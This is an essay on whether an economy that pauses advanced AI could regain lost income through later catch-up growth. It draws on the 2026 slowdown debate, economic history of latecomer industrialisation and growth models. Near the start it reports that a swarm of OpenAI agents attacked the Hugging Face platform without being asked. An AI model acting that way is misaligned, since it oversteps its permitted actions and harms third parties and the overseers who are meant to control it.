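# Whether a temporary AI pause can be recovered through later catch-up growth

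## What counts as recovering from a pause

An economy that pauses advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for some years may well end up poorer than one that continues. Once it resumes, it might close the gap through catch-up growth, which means growing faster than the leader by adopting technology that others have already paid to develop. The countries that industrialised after Britain are a loose precedent, since the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron traced their rapid growth partly to borrowed technology. Whether an economy could recover from an AI pause in the same way depends on what "recover" means, because a country can return to the leader's growth rate and still be permanently a quarter poorer than it would have been.

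### The argument over slowing down

The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down how fast it improves its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take the time they need to make each one safe, with outside evaluators checking that they have. This might give the world "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

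Officials in Washington were much less receptive. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, wanted Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Companies that wanted to slow down were free to do so. President Trump showed no interest in pacing AI development either. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering, although Leicht and Singer, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), thought China's position could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. In Chinese state media, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*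 (2026) quoted the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

The proposals have since diverged in how strict they are. At the mild end, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a legal speed limit, under which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days after developing it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day that this was too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an international deal, and resume, as slowly as it safely can, only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing. On 7 December Senator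 Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on both advanced model development and data centre construction (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The bill described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) would ban superintelligent AI permanently, so there would be no resumption after which to measure a recovery.

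Johnson and Amodei both oppose a moratorium and worry about America's position relative to China, but they disagree about whether government should limit the pace of development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's case for a limit on self-improving AI, which is that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. Governments can reasonably care about rank, but it is only one of several things a country could lose in a pause. A country might keep its rank and still lose a good deal of income.

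### Which pause, and by whom

A development pause halts or slows the building of more capable AI while existing systems stay in use. An adoption pause halts or slows the use of advanced AI across an economy, whoever builds it. Nearly all the pauses under discussion in late 2026 are development pauses, though Slotkin's would affect the use of AI more than most, because the data centres that train new models also run existing ones.

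Building AI models and using them do not always go together. A country could stop building models but keep buying them from abroad, which might barely affect its offices and factories. It could also build excellent models and forbid its hospitals and banks to use them. An economy can fall behind in use even without a ban. Fitzgerald (2026) reported a World Bank warning that developing countries have only a narrow window to benefit from AI and risk falling behind if they do not lay the foundations for using it. Income depends on use, so the relevant measure is the delay, D, the number of years by which an economy's productive use of AI trails that of the frontier, which is the economy using the most advanced technology at the time.

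D need not equal the length of the pause on paper. Lifland's group modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, assuming generously that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In the median result, full automation of AI research arrives about two months late and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months late. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, with other research carrying on, caused a delay of only two or three days. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty around these medians is wide, and they describe when capable systems would exist, which is before firms would be making money with them. Still, they show that a drastic-sounding rule can delay very little, while a brief restriction can add up to a long delay if it applies again at every step of a fast process.

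Who pauses matters just as much. Johnson's objection assumes that America stops and China does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a smaller version of the same problem among companies. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind the rest. For this reason, Amodei's plan starts with a step Anthropic takes by itself (admitting outside evaluators), then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with China and other authoritarian states. If only the companies in democratic countries paused, the pause would still be one-sided.

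An economy that pauses alone can later buy or imitate what others invented in the meantime. If every country pauses together, none falls behind the others, but none has made advances that the rest can copy.

### Two economies, two years apart

Suppose two economies, F (for frontier) and P (for pausing), start out identical. Each has an income of 100 that grows by 2 per cent a year. Growth compounds, so income rises by 2 in the first year and by 2 per cent of 102 in the second, and the yearly increase keeps getting larger. Income doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent growth and in just over four years at 18 per cent.

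F adopts advanced AI now. P adopts it two years later, so D is 2, the upper end of the time Amodei hopes to gain. Suppose AI immediately raises growth from 2 to 18 per cent a year, so the growth boost, B, is 16 percentage points. The growth figures come from *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note that models how late adoption of AI affects poorer countries. The note borrows the 18 per cent from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh as a benchmark for an economy in which machines can do every task, not as a forecast. In the note, growth climbs to that rate over fifteen years. This example assumes an immediate jump to simplify the arithmetic.

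If growth compounds continuously, an economy growing at rate g for t years multiplies its income by e^(g×t), where e is about 2.718. After two years F has 100 × e^(0.18×2), or 143, while P has 100 × e^(0.02×2), or 104. P then adopts AI and also grows at 18 per cent.

| Year | Income of F | Income of P | Difference | P as a share of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 120 | 102 | 18 | 85% |
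| 2 | 143 | 104 | 39 | 73% |
| 5 | 246 | 179 | 67 | 73% |
| 10 | 605 | 439 | 166 | 73% |

Much of the confusion about falling behind comes from mixing up the last two columns. The difference in income keeps growing, because both economies are growing and P's 18 per cent applies to a smaller base. The relative gap, measured by P's income as a share of F's, stops widening as soon as their growth rates match. That share then stays at e^(−B×D), which here is e^(−0.32), or 0.73, because nothing in the arithmetic moves it back towards 1.

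How alarming this is depends heavily on B. If AI raised growth only from 2 to 5 per cent, the same two-year delay would leave P at 94 per cent of F. If AI added half a percentage point, which is nearer to what most mainstream economists expect, P would be at 99 per cent of F and few people would notice. Even in the 18 per cent case, the delay looks modest when measured in time, because P reaches each level of income about 21 months after F, but income grows a lot in 21 months when the economy doubles every four years.

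### Four yardsticks

"Recovery" could mean any of these:

1. P's growth returns to the frontier's rate.
2. P's income returns to the frontier's level.
3. P's income returns to its no-pause path, the income it would have had without the pause.
4. P makes good the income it lost on the way.

P passes the growth test in year 2, on the day it adopts AI, but never passes any of the other tests. After ten years, its growth has fully recovered and is indistinguishable from F's, but its income is still 27 per cent lower. Its total shortfall since the start is about 740, more than seven times its annual income before the pause.

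To reach F's level, P has to grow faster than F until its extra annual growth, multiplied by the number of years it lasts, equals the gap of 0.32 (B times D). Closing the gap by year 10 leaves eight years, so P needs 4 extra percentage points a year, or 22 per cent growth against F's 18. Whether a latecomer can grow that fast by copying is an empirical question.

In this example, F's income is also P's no-pause path, because the two started out identical. Real countries started at different income levels. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the essay that Latham-Proença's note accompanies, puts income per person in Mali in 1800 at about a fifth of Britain's. If Mali had industrialised alongside Britain, with no delay and the same boost to growth, it would have stayed at about a fifth, on its own best path but far from the frontier.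 Conversely, a country that starts in the lead could pause, let its rival draw level, and pass the frontier test while well below where it would otherwise have been. In a worldwide pause, the frontier test doesn't measure the loss, because the frontier is delayed too. If F and P both wait two years, P has 100 per cent of F's income throughout, but both have 104 in year 2 instead of 143.

The no-pause path is the better measure of what a pause costs, but it is much harder to use because nobody can observe it. Statisticians can look up the frontier's income, but they have to estimate what a country would have earned without the pause, usually from similar countries that did not pause. The estimate will be wrong if the pause also affected those countries, for example because engineers and investment moved there from the country that paused.

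Recovering the lost income takes more than drawing level. Suppose P grows at 22 per cent and draws level with F in year 10. By then it has earned about 325 less than F in total, and to earn that back it has to become richer than F. If it could keep growing at 22 per cent, this would take nearly four more years, by which time P would be about 17 per cent richer than F. With later income discounted at 4 per cent a year, the rate Latham-Proença uses, it would take about four and a half years. Copying alone offers no obvious way to do this, since a latecomer that has drawn level has nothing left to copy.

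Which tests P passes also depends on what happens to F. Coefficient Giving's essay describes four possible futures after the initial takeoff. In one, growth settles at a high rate everywhere, as in the table, and P passes only the growth test. In another, the boost keeps rising without limit, and P fails the growth test too because it is always two years further back on the curve. In a third, poorer economies grow faster than the frontier and close the gap while growth stays high.

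In the remaining future, the boost fades, and P recovers without copying any faster. Suppose AI gives each economy ten years of 18 per cent growth, after which growth drops back to 2 per cent. F slows in year 10, but P still has two fast years left, so their incomes are equal by year 12. P has then passed the first three tests, so it recovers from a delay far more easily when AI gives a one-off gain than when AI permanently raises the growth rate. However, P never makes up the income it lost before year 12, which comes to about 916, over nine times a year's income at the start.

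Even that figure measures only money, and it treats P as one long-lived person who can be poor now and rich later. Later growth, however fast, can't compensate people who die before it arrives. Amodei's first essay mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. If a pause delayed a cure, other families would lose people in the same way.

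## How latecomers caught up in the past

In the example of the two economies, P catches up with F by year 10 only if it grows 4 percentage points a year faster for eight years. Japan, South Korea and China each grew faster than the United States by roughly that much for about thirty years. However, they started with between 6 and 22 per cent of American income, whereas P starts with 73 per cent of F's. Most countries that were once as poor as those three never caught up at all.

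### What a latecomer can borrow

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) compared how Britain industrialised with how Germany, Russia and other European countries did so later. The later countries could import machines that others had spent decades developing, along with the know-how to run them. The longer a country waited, the more inventions it could adopt, so the reward for industrialising grew.

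Gerschenkron used the word "tension" for the contrast between a backward country's actual condition and what it could gain from industrializing. While the potential gain was modest, obstacles usually prevented industrialization. When the gain became large enough, industry took off suddenly and grew fast. Development also had to start in many industries at once, because a railway needs coal mines, and on a large scale, because half a railway does not connect an inland town to a port.

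Gerschenkron thought that latecomers did better with the newest machines than with simple methods that used a lot of cheap labour. Peasants were plentiful, but workers used to factory discipline were scarce and took a long time to train, so it helped that modern equipment needed fewer of them. German blast furnaces soon surpassed the English ones, and by the early twentieth century those in southern Russia were overtaking the German ones. This didn't work in every industry, though. Latecomers were slow to make modern machine tools, which took special skills, and England kept its lead in cotton textiles throughout the nineteenth century.

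Latecomers also had to find the money for machines. Britain had industrialised slowly enough to finance its factories from the profits of trade, farming and industry itself. Germany was building bigger plants in less time, and its capital was scarce and scattered, so its banks made long-term loans to industrial firms and took a large part in running them, which English banks did not do. Russian banks could not do the same because capital was even scarcer and fraudulent bankruptcy was so common that the public would not have trusted a bank with its savings. The Russian state instead raised the money through taxes and spent it on railways and subsidies to industry.

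Fishlow (2003), in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*, says Gerschenkron's central idea was that backward countries found substitutes for things that others had taken to be prerequisites of industrial growth. Some of the history is open to dispute. The economic historian Munro thinks Gerschenkron's influence has led others to exaggerate the role of the investment banks, which financed very large projects but hardly all of German industrialisation.

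The Russian case suggests that growth may not rebound as soon as a restriction ends. Russia abolished serfdom, the greatest obstacle to its industry, in 1861. Industrial growth stayed fairly low for almost a quarter of a century, and took off only when the government began building railways on a huge scale in the mid-1880s. Gerschenkron also believed that a long delay could do damage that borrowing would not repair. If Russia had freed the serfs decades earlier, he argued, peasant discontent would never have grown strong enough for the revolution to succeed.

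Gerschenkron credited the idea of borrowed technology to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who had written in 1915 about Germany's rise and thought that being the industrial leader also carried penalties. *Veblen and the origin of the catching-up hypothesis* points out that Veblen did not test the idea against data. Economists began to do that in earnest in the 1980s.

### Why most poor countries stayed behind

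The poorest countries often don't grow fastest, even though they have the largest backlog of technology to adopt. *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains why one might expect a backlog to speed up growth and why it often isn't enough.

A poorer country can grow faster than the leader because the machines it replaces are further out of date. Suppose a factory in the leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine that was the best available when the factory bought it. The new machine brings 20 years of progress. If a factory in a poorer country replaces a machine of the same age that was already 30 years out of date when it was new, the same replacement brings 50 years of progress. This advantage shrinks as the poorer country modernises its factories, so catch-up growth tends to slow down.

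A country that has used obsolete machinery for decades usually has reasons for doing so, and the same reasons make it harder to use new machinery. Abramovitz says such countries lack "social capability", which includes education, technical skill, experience of running large firms and a financial system that can fund them. It also depends on how easily new firms can challenge established ones. The countries with the best prospects of catching up are therefore "technologically backward but socially advanced".

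Abramovitz admitted that "no one knows just what [social capability] means or how to measure it". This is a serious weakness, because one can explain after the fact any failure to catch up by saying that the country lacked social capability. Economists now often speak of absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, institutions and infrastructure that let an economy use foreign technology, but this is no easier to measure.

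The table shows income per person in a few countries as a percentage of America's, which itself grew by about 2 per cent a year. The figures come from Lin's *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (2016), which uses historical estimates by the economist Angus Maddison.

| Country | 1950 | 1980 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 72 | 73 |
| South Korea | 9 | 22 | 63 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 22 |
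| Hong Kong | 23 | 57 | 102 |
| Germany | 41 | 76 | 67 |
| Argentina | 52 | 44 | 35 |

Between 1950 and 1980, Japan's economy grew more than 4 percentage points a year faster than that of the United States. Between 1980 and 2008, South Korea's grew nearly 4 points faster and China's more than 4.5. These three countries were exceptions. More than 80 per cent of countries have consistently had half of America's income or less, and the share with a tenth or less has stayed near 40 per cent.

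Lin agrees with Gerschenkron that latecomers have an advantage. They can adopt technology already developed elsewhere, and they have few users of older methods to resist it. But Lin thinks many governments wasted this advantage after the Second World War by trying to jump straight into the heavy industries of the rich countries. They protected those industries from imports and steered capital to them, much as the Russian state had done in the 1890s. These countries acquired the industries but did not reach the productivity of the rich countries. They typically grew fast while the investment lasted, then stagnated for long periods and had frequent crises.

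Mali did much worse. Its income was a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Estimates for that long ago are rough, and Lin, relying on Maddison, puts the richest country's income in 1820 at less than four times the poorest's, which is less than the fivefold gap above. Still, Mali's growth had to be only 0.7 percentage points a year slower than Britain's for its relative income to fall that far in about 225 years. The gap widened even though Mali could, in principle, have borrowed two centuries of inventions.

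### Do poorer countries grow faster?

Economists say that incomes converge when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, seemed to find very strong convergence. Using Maddison's data on 16 industrialised countries, he compared each country's output per hour of work in 1870 with its growth from then until 1979. The lower a country started, the faster it grew, and the starting level alone accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in growth. In 1870 Australia, the leader, produced about eight times as much per hour as Japan, which came last. By 1979 the United States led, and it produced only about twice as much per hour as Japan, which was still last.

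The economist J. Bradford De Long objected in a 1988 reply to Baumol that the outcome had determined the choice of countries, since all 16 had become rich by 1979. A country that started poor and stayed poor could not be in the sample, so the countries in it that started poor must have grown fast. Argentina, for example, was not among the 16. It was richer than Germany or Japan in 1950 and has lost ground ever since.

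The economist Paul Romer had already raised this problem, and Baumol responded by selecting countries by their income at the start of the period instead. Among the countries that were wealthiest in 1950 or 1960, he still found convergence, though it was weaker. Among all 72 countries with data, he found none, and starting income explained virtually nothing about later growth. Errors in the data can also create the appearance of convergence, because an estimate that makes a country look poorer than it was in 1870 also makes its later growth look faster.

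Abramovitz used the same 16 countries and acknowledged that they were a biased sample. Even so, he found that in more than a century the other 15 had on average made no net gain on the United States, which had also kept advancing. The 15 had drawn closer to one another, and the countries furthest behind had gained a good deal.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. Parello and Venturini (2025) review several of them in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*. Kremer, Willis and You found in 2021 that poorer countries had been catching up since the mid-1990s, even without adjusting for differences in schooling or institutions. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, also in 2021, put the rate at 0.7 per cent of the remaining gap a year. At that rate, a country needs about a century to close half the gap.

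Patel and his co-authors have since changed their minds. In *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026), they concluded that poor countries were falling behind again. The writer David Oks attributes the reversal to the end of a commodities boom. As China built new industry, incomes rose in countries that exported copper, iron, oil and soybeans, and their growth collapsed when Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. If Oks is right, much of the convergence during the boom had little to do with adopting technology, so it is poor evidence for what a latecomer can gain by copying.

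### A rich country that pauses by choice

P is in a much better position than Mali. It still has its universities, engineers, courts, banks and power grid, and lacks only the technology that F adopted during the pause. Comparisons with poor countries could therefore make P's recovery look harder than it would be.

*Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) provides theoretical support for this view, building on the ideas of Gerschenkron and Abramovitz. In its model, every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate, but its income relative to the frontier depends on lasting features such as its absorptive capacity, its institutions and how easily firms can borrow. A country that falls further behind than these features warrant has more to copy, so it grows faster until it returns to its usual relative income. Poor countries stay poor because the features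 that hold them back persist. In this model, a pause that left P's features intact would do no permanent damage to its position.

The model's long run could be very long, though. Parello and Venturini cite an older finding, Robert Barro's "iron law", that countries close about 2 per cent of the gap a year. This usually refers to the gap between a country's present income and the level that its own schools and institutions could support, which is also the relevant gap for P. At 2 per cent a year, P would rise from 73 to only 77 per cent of F's income in ten years, and to 85 per cent in 35. The 2 per cent estimate comes from ordinary times and mostly from poorer countries, so it is a benchmark for P, not a forecast. Still, to catch up quickly, P would have to copy much faster than countries usually have.

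Western Europe and Japan after the Second World War are probably the closest precedent. Many of these countries were already industrialised and had skilled workers and experienced firms. The war set them back. According to Abramovitz, the average productivity gap behind the United States widened by 39 per cent between 1938 and 1950. They then caught up quickly for nearly a quarter of a century. This is encouraging for P because it suggests that a capable economy can fall behind for reasons unrelated to its abilities and grow very fast afterwards.

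Post-war Europe and Japan caught up partly by moving underemployed farm workers into factories, which raises output even if the factories use nothing new. In the 15 countries that Abramovitz compared with the United States, farming's share of employment fell from 48 per cent in 1870 to 8 per cent in 1979. A rich country that paused AI today would have few farm workers left to move, so it could not repeat this part of catch-up growth. The post-war countries also had a larger gap to close, because many of the American methods they had not yet adopted dated from before the war.

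Catch-up can stall before a latecomer draws level. Japan's income was 72 per cent of America's in 1980, almost exactly P's position relative to F, and 73 per cent in 2008. Among the countries that Lin counts as having gained substantially on the United States since 1950, nine had between 70 and 81 per cent of its income in 1980. By 2008 none of them had drawn level, and four had fallen further behind.

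One explanation, from Parello and Venturini, is that a firm has to pay a fixed cost to adapt foreign technology. If the firm's country is only a little way behind the leader, the extra profit may not cover that cost, so the country grows as fast as the leader but stays permanently poorer. In their model a country can also be too far behind to benefit, which happens below roughly a quarter of America's capital per worker. P would be well above that level, but it might be too close to the leader for its firms to recover the cost of adapting the leader's technology.

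Still, P has more left to copy than Japan had in 1980. There may have been little American technology left that would have closed Japan's remaining gap, because income per person also depends on how many hours people work and how well shops, offices and farms are run. P's gap is entirely technology it has not yet adopted. Its machines and software may be only two years out of date, but in those two years F has pulled ahead by as much as an economy normally grows in 16 years. That gives P's firms a strong reason to pay to adopt the newer technology.

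Hong Kong, Singapore and Ireland show that an economy can keep catching up beyond the point where Japan stopped. Between 1980 and 2008 they went from about half of America's income to between 89 and 102 per cent of it, gaining a little over 2 percentage points a year. At that pace P would need about 15 years, rather than eight, to close its gap. All three are small economies unusually open to foreign companies, so they may not be a good guide for a country the size of the United States.

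P's institutions could also hinder its catch-up as well as help it. Abramovitz noted that a country's schools and firms can suit an existing technology so well that they adapt badly to the next one. P also has more established companies and professions with reason to resist new methods than Lin's latecomers do. In post-war Europe and Japan, defeat and political reform had weakened many of the groups that might have resisted. A pause does not weaken such groups in a comparable way, and the companies that did well under the restrictions may lobby to keep them.

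P's abilities may also decline while it waits. Abramovitz gives the example of Ireland during the first industrial revolution, when British factory-made cotton ruined the Irish linen industry and young men left for jobs in Britain and America. These losses delayed Ireland's industrial growth for a long time. If F's companies similarly took P's customers and hired P's best engineers, P would resume with less absorptive capacity than it had when it stopped. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, P would then be permanently poorer relative to F, even though its growth rate recovered.

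## How a delay opens an income gap when growth is rising

In the example of F and P, AI raised growth from 2 to 18 per cent overnight. A real economy would speed up over years, as machines took over one kind of work after another. A two-year delay would then reduce P's income only slightly at first, and most of the gap could open long after the pause ended.

### From cheaper machines to faster growth

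Latham-Proença treats an economy as a list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Coefficient Giving's essay gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, the worker it replaces costs $65,000 a year, so the robot saves the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the robot would cost the employer $48,000 more. As AI improves, the cost of doing a task by machine falls, and more tasks become worth automating. The share of tasks that machines do follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left.

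Growth rises with this share because the economy needs all of its tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for skipping another. While people still do some of the work, each extra machine adds less than the one before because there are only so many people to do the rest. This limit weakens as machines take over more tasks. If machines could do everything, including building more machines, this limit would disappear, and the economy could grow as fast as it reinvested its output.

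The 18 per cent comes from a simulation of such an economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). Each unit of machinery produces half a unit of output a year, the economy invests 56 per cent of its output, and a tenth of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machinery therefore grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 per cent a year, and output grows at the same rate.

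Latham-Proença models growth in the years before full automation as a smooth curve from 2 to 18 per cent. Growth is 7.7 per cent once machines have taken over half of the work that people do now, and 12.1 per cent at three quarters. Automating the last quarter adds slightly more to growth than automating the first half, so the result is very sensitive to whether robots can do physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that its essay's main point would matter much less if they couldn't. In the central case the transition takes 15 years, with a few years for AI research and software and roughly another decade for factories, power supply, regulation and the reorganisation of firms.

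### How the gap adds up

A latecomer goes through the same transition D years after the frontier, so it gets the same boost to growth D years late. If AI adds b(t) percentage points to the frontier's growth in year t, it adds b(t − D) percentage points to the latecomer's growth that year.

It helps to work with the natural logarithm of income, because growth rates over successive years can then simply be added together. In year t the log gap widens by b(t) − b(t − D). Over the whole period, an economy that adopts AI without delay has received every boost up to now, whereas the latecomer has received every boost up to D years ago. The difference between them is the sum of the boosts in the last D years:

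ln(income without the delay ÷ income with it) = ∫ b(s) ds, from s = t − D to s = t

While the boost is rising, each year that enters this sum has a larger boost than the year that drops out, so the gap widens. Once the boost has stayed at its final level, B, for D years, the sum stays at B × D and the ratio of the two incomes stays at e^(B×D). Ordinary growth cancels out of the ratio because it is the same with or without the delay.

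The sum includes only boosts from the last D years, so the relative gap depends on how much AI has added to growth in that period, not on how rich AI has already made the frontier.

In Latham-Proença's central case, the delay is 10 years and the final boost to growth is 16 percentage points. In year 10, a poor country that adopts AI without delay has about 1.4 times the income it would have with the delay. The ratio rises to 2.7 in year 15 and 4.95 in year 25, then stays there because the model "contains no force that closes it". This ratio compares the country's income with and without the delay, so its gap with the frontier could be larger or smaller.

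The table shows the effect of changing one input. The income ratios are calculated from e^(B×D). The last column is based on Latham-Proença's estimates of lost welfare, in which a 1 per cent rise in income counts equally for rich and poor people.

| Change to the central case | Final income ratio | Welfare lost in 25 years (central case = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 100 |
| Delay of 5 years | 2.2 | 60 |
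| Delay of 20 years | 24.5 | 123 |
| Machines take over half of human tasks | 1.8 | 37 |
| Machines take over three quarters | 2.7 | 64 |
| Full automation brings 10% growth | 2.2 | 52 |
| Full automation brings 30% growth | 16.4 | 170 |
| Transition takes 5 years | 5.0 | 147 |
| Transition takes 30 years | 5.0 | 40 |

The length of the transition affects how soon the gap opens but not how large it becomes. Doubling the delay to 20 years greatly increases the final ratio but has a modest effect on welfare, because the ratio would not reach 24.5 until year 35.

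Latham-Proença claims little precision for these results, and the model leaves out trade, migration and investment between countries, which could narrow or widen the gap.

### When the delay is a choice

Latham-Proença built the model for poor countries, where the delay arises because machines are expensive to run and labour is cheap. If machines cost R times as much relative to labour as they do at the frontier, and machine costs halve every h years, the delay in years is D = h × log₂(R). If costs halve every three years, a country with a tenfold disadvantage waits about ten years. Comin and Mestieri's historical data on how late poorer countries adopted computers and mobile phones suggest a broadly similar figure.

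Coefficient Giving's essay discusses heavy regulation of AI in rich countries only as something that might help poor countries keep up. It describes regulation on the necessary scale as unlikely, because competition between the United States, China and Europe pushes governments to regulate less.

The formula for D doesn't account for P's delay. P has the same wages and machine costs as F, so R is 1 and the formula gives a delay of zero. P is late only because of its pause. If the model applied literally, P's firms would automate everything that F's firms had already found profitable as soon as the pause ended, and P's growth would jump to F's rate. P would miss only the boosts of the first two years, when F automated about 6 per cent of the work people used to do. F would remain about 0.4 per cent richer than P.

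Suppose instead that P has to start at the beginning of the S-curve and remains two years behind F. F's lead is only 0.4 per cent in year 2, when the pause ends. It grows to 3 per cent in year 5, 18 per cent in year 10 and 36 per cent in year 15, and settles at 38 per cent in year 17. This is the same gap as in the earlier example, in which P had 73 per cent of F's income.

The same two-year pause could therefore cost P almost nothing or over a quarter of its income, depending on whether P resumes where F is now or where F was two years ago. Neither case is realistic. P's firms couldn't install two years' worth of machines overnight, and Latham-Proença acknowledges that the model ignores the fixed costs of adopting a technology. But P wouldn't have to repeat every step at F's original pace. It would probably be closer to the first case if it had stopped developing models but could buy F's,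 and it would be closer to the second if it had to build everything itself.

A country that expects to rejoin quickly would also lose less by pausing early, while AI is adding little to growth. Once AI is adding 16 points a year to F's growth, if P goes two years without that boost, F ends up 38 per cent ahead, even if P's growth recovers fully as soon as the pause ends.

Korinek and Suh simulated a government that permanently restricts automation. In their scenario, machines could do all work within 20 years. The government does not intervene until year 14, when it starts slowing automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced. Because the restrictions are never lifted, the result applies more to a permanent restraint than to a pause.

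However, wages in that simulation keep growing under the restrictions, whereas without them wages collapse because machines can eventually do every task that people do. P's workers might therefore do better than F's for a time, even though P's average income was lower. But Korinek and Suh also find that wages can rise rapidly under full automation if AI speeds up research enough.

### How large the boost might be

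If P stays two years behind throughout, a boost of 2.5 points leaves F about 5 per cent ahead, and a boost of 16 points leaves it 38 per cent ahead. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade vary even more widely, from 0.1 to 30 points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A lasting boost of 0.1 points would put F 0.2 per cent ahead, and one of 30 points would put it 82 per cent ahead.

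In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three scenarios for the United States. Without AI, the economy grows at 2 per cent a year in 2030. With AI, it grows at 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent, depending on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. If those boosts lasted, a two-year delay would leave F ahead by 0.8, 7 or 31 per cent. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected of AI. When they put the answers into the model, the median growth rate was 5.3 per cent, close to the middle scenario.

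Professional forecasters expect less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, academic economists, employees of AI companies and three other groups predicted American growth, and the median forecast in each group was 2.5 per cent. That is half a point above the usual medium-run forecast of 2 per cent, and would put F only 1 per cent ahead. Double-digit growth in rich countries is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, according to an opinion piece summarised in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double digit growth*. On these views, a two-year pause would have only a minor economic effect, though the effect would be major if AI added ten points or more to growth and kept doing so. Growth could rise that much before robots take over physical work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 13.4 points to growth in 2030 while affecting only 30 per cent of the economy's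 tasks, all of them cognitive.

### Four possible futures

After the transition, the gap depends on what happens to the boost. The table applies the four yardsticks to the futures in Coefficient Giving's essay, assuming that P stays two years behind until the transition ends. F's income again shows what P's would have been without the pause.

| Future | Returns to F's growth rate | Returns to F's income and its own no-pause path | Makes good the lost income |
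|---|---|---|---|
| The boost lasts | Yes | No | No |
| The boost fades | Yes | Yes | No |
| The boost keeps rising | No | No | No |
| The latecomer outgrows the frontier | Yes | Yes, given enough time | Only if it overtakes F |

The gap stays at e^(B×D) only if P eventually gets the whole boost. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of the essay, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. If P's final boost were 15 points and F's were 16, the gap would widen by another 1 per cent every year, and P would also fail the growth test. This seems a bigger danger for Mali than for a rich country, unless the rich country's pause left lasting restrictions on what AI may do.

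**The boost fades.** The gap closes because the sum of recent boosts falls to zero. If the boost fell to half a percentage point instead of zero, P would end up 1 per cent behind.

There are good reasons to expect the extra growth to fade somewhat. Korinek and Suh added to their model an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Even when this input accounts for only a tenth of production, the stock of machines approaches a ceiling, and growth from adding machines runs out. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, most of the extra growth comes from AI spreading to new tasks and getting better at them. That raises income a great deal while it lasts, but growth should slow once AI has spread as far as it will. The scenarios stop in 2030, so they don't show when this would happen.

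**The boost keeps rising.** In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that AI able to do all human work would let an economy turn its output into more labour. That labour would produce more output, which could pay for still more labour, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve:

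Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

The growth rate at time t is k × Y(t), where Y(t) is income and k determines how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. When the economy doubles in size, its growth rate also doubles. If income starts at Y₀, it becomes infinite at a finite time, when k × Y₀ × t reaches 1.

Davidson's charts compare countries of different sizes, but the formula also works for a delay, because on this curve a smaller economy is exactly where a larger one was some years earlier. Suppose F is 20 years from its blow-up date and P is 22 years from its own. The ratio of F's income to P's is then (22 − t) ÷ (20 − t). F is 10 per cent ahead at the start and 20 per cent ahead in year 10. It has twice P's income by year 18 and three times by year 19. P is still only two years behind in year 18, but its growth rate hasn't caught up either, at 25 per cent a year against F's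 50.

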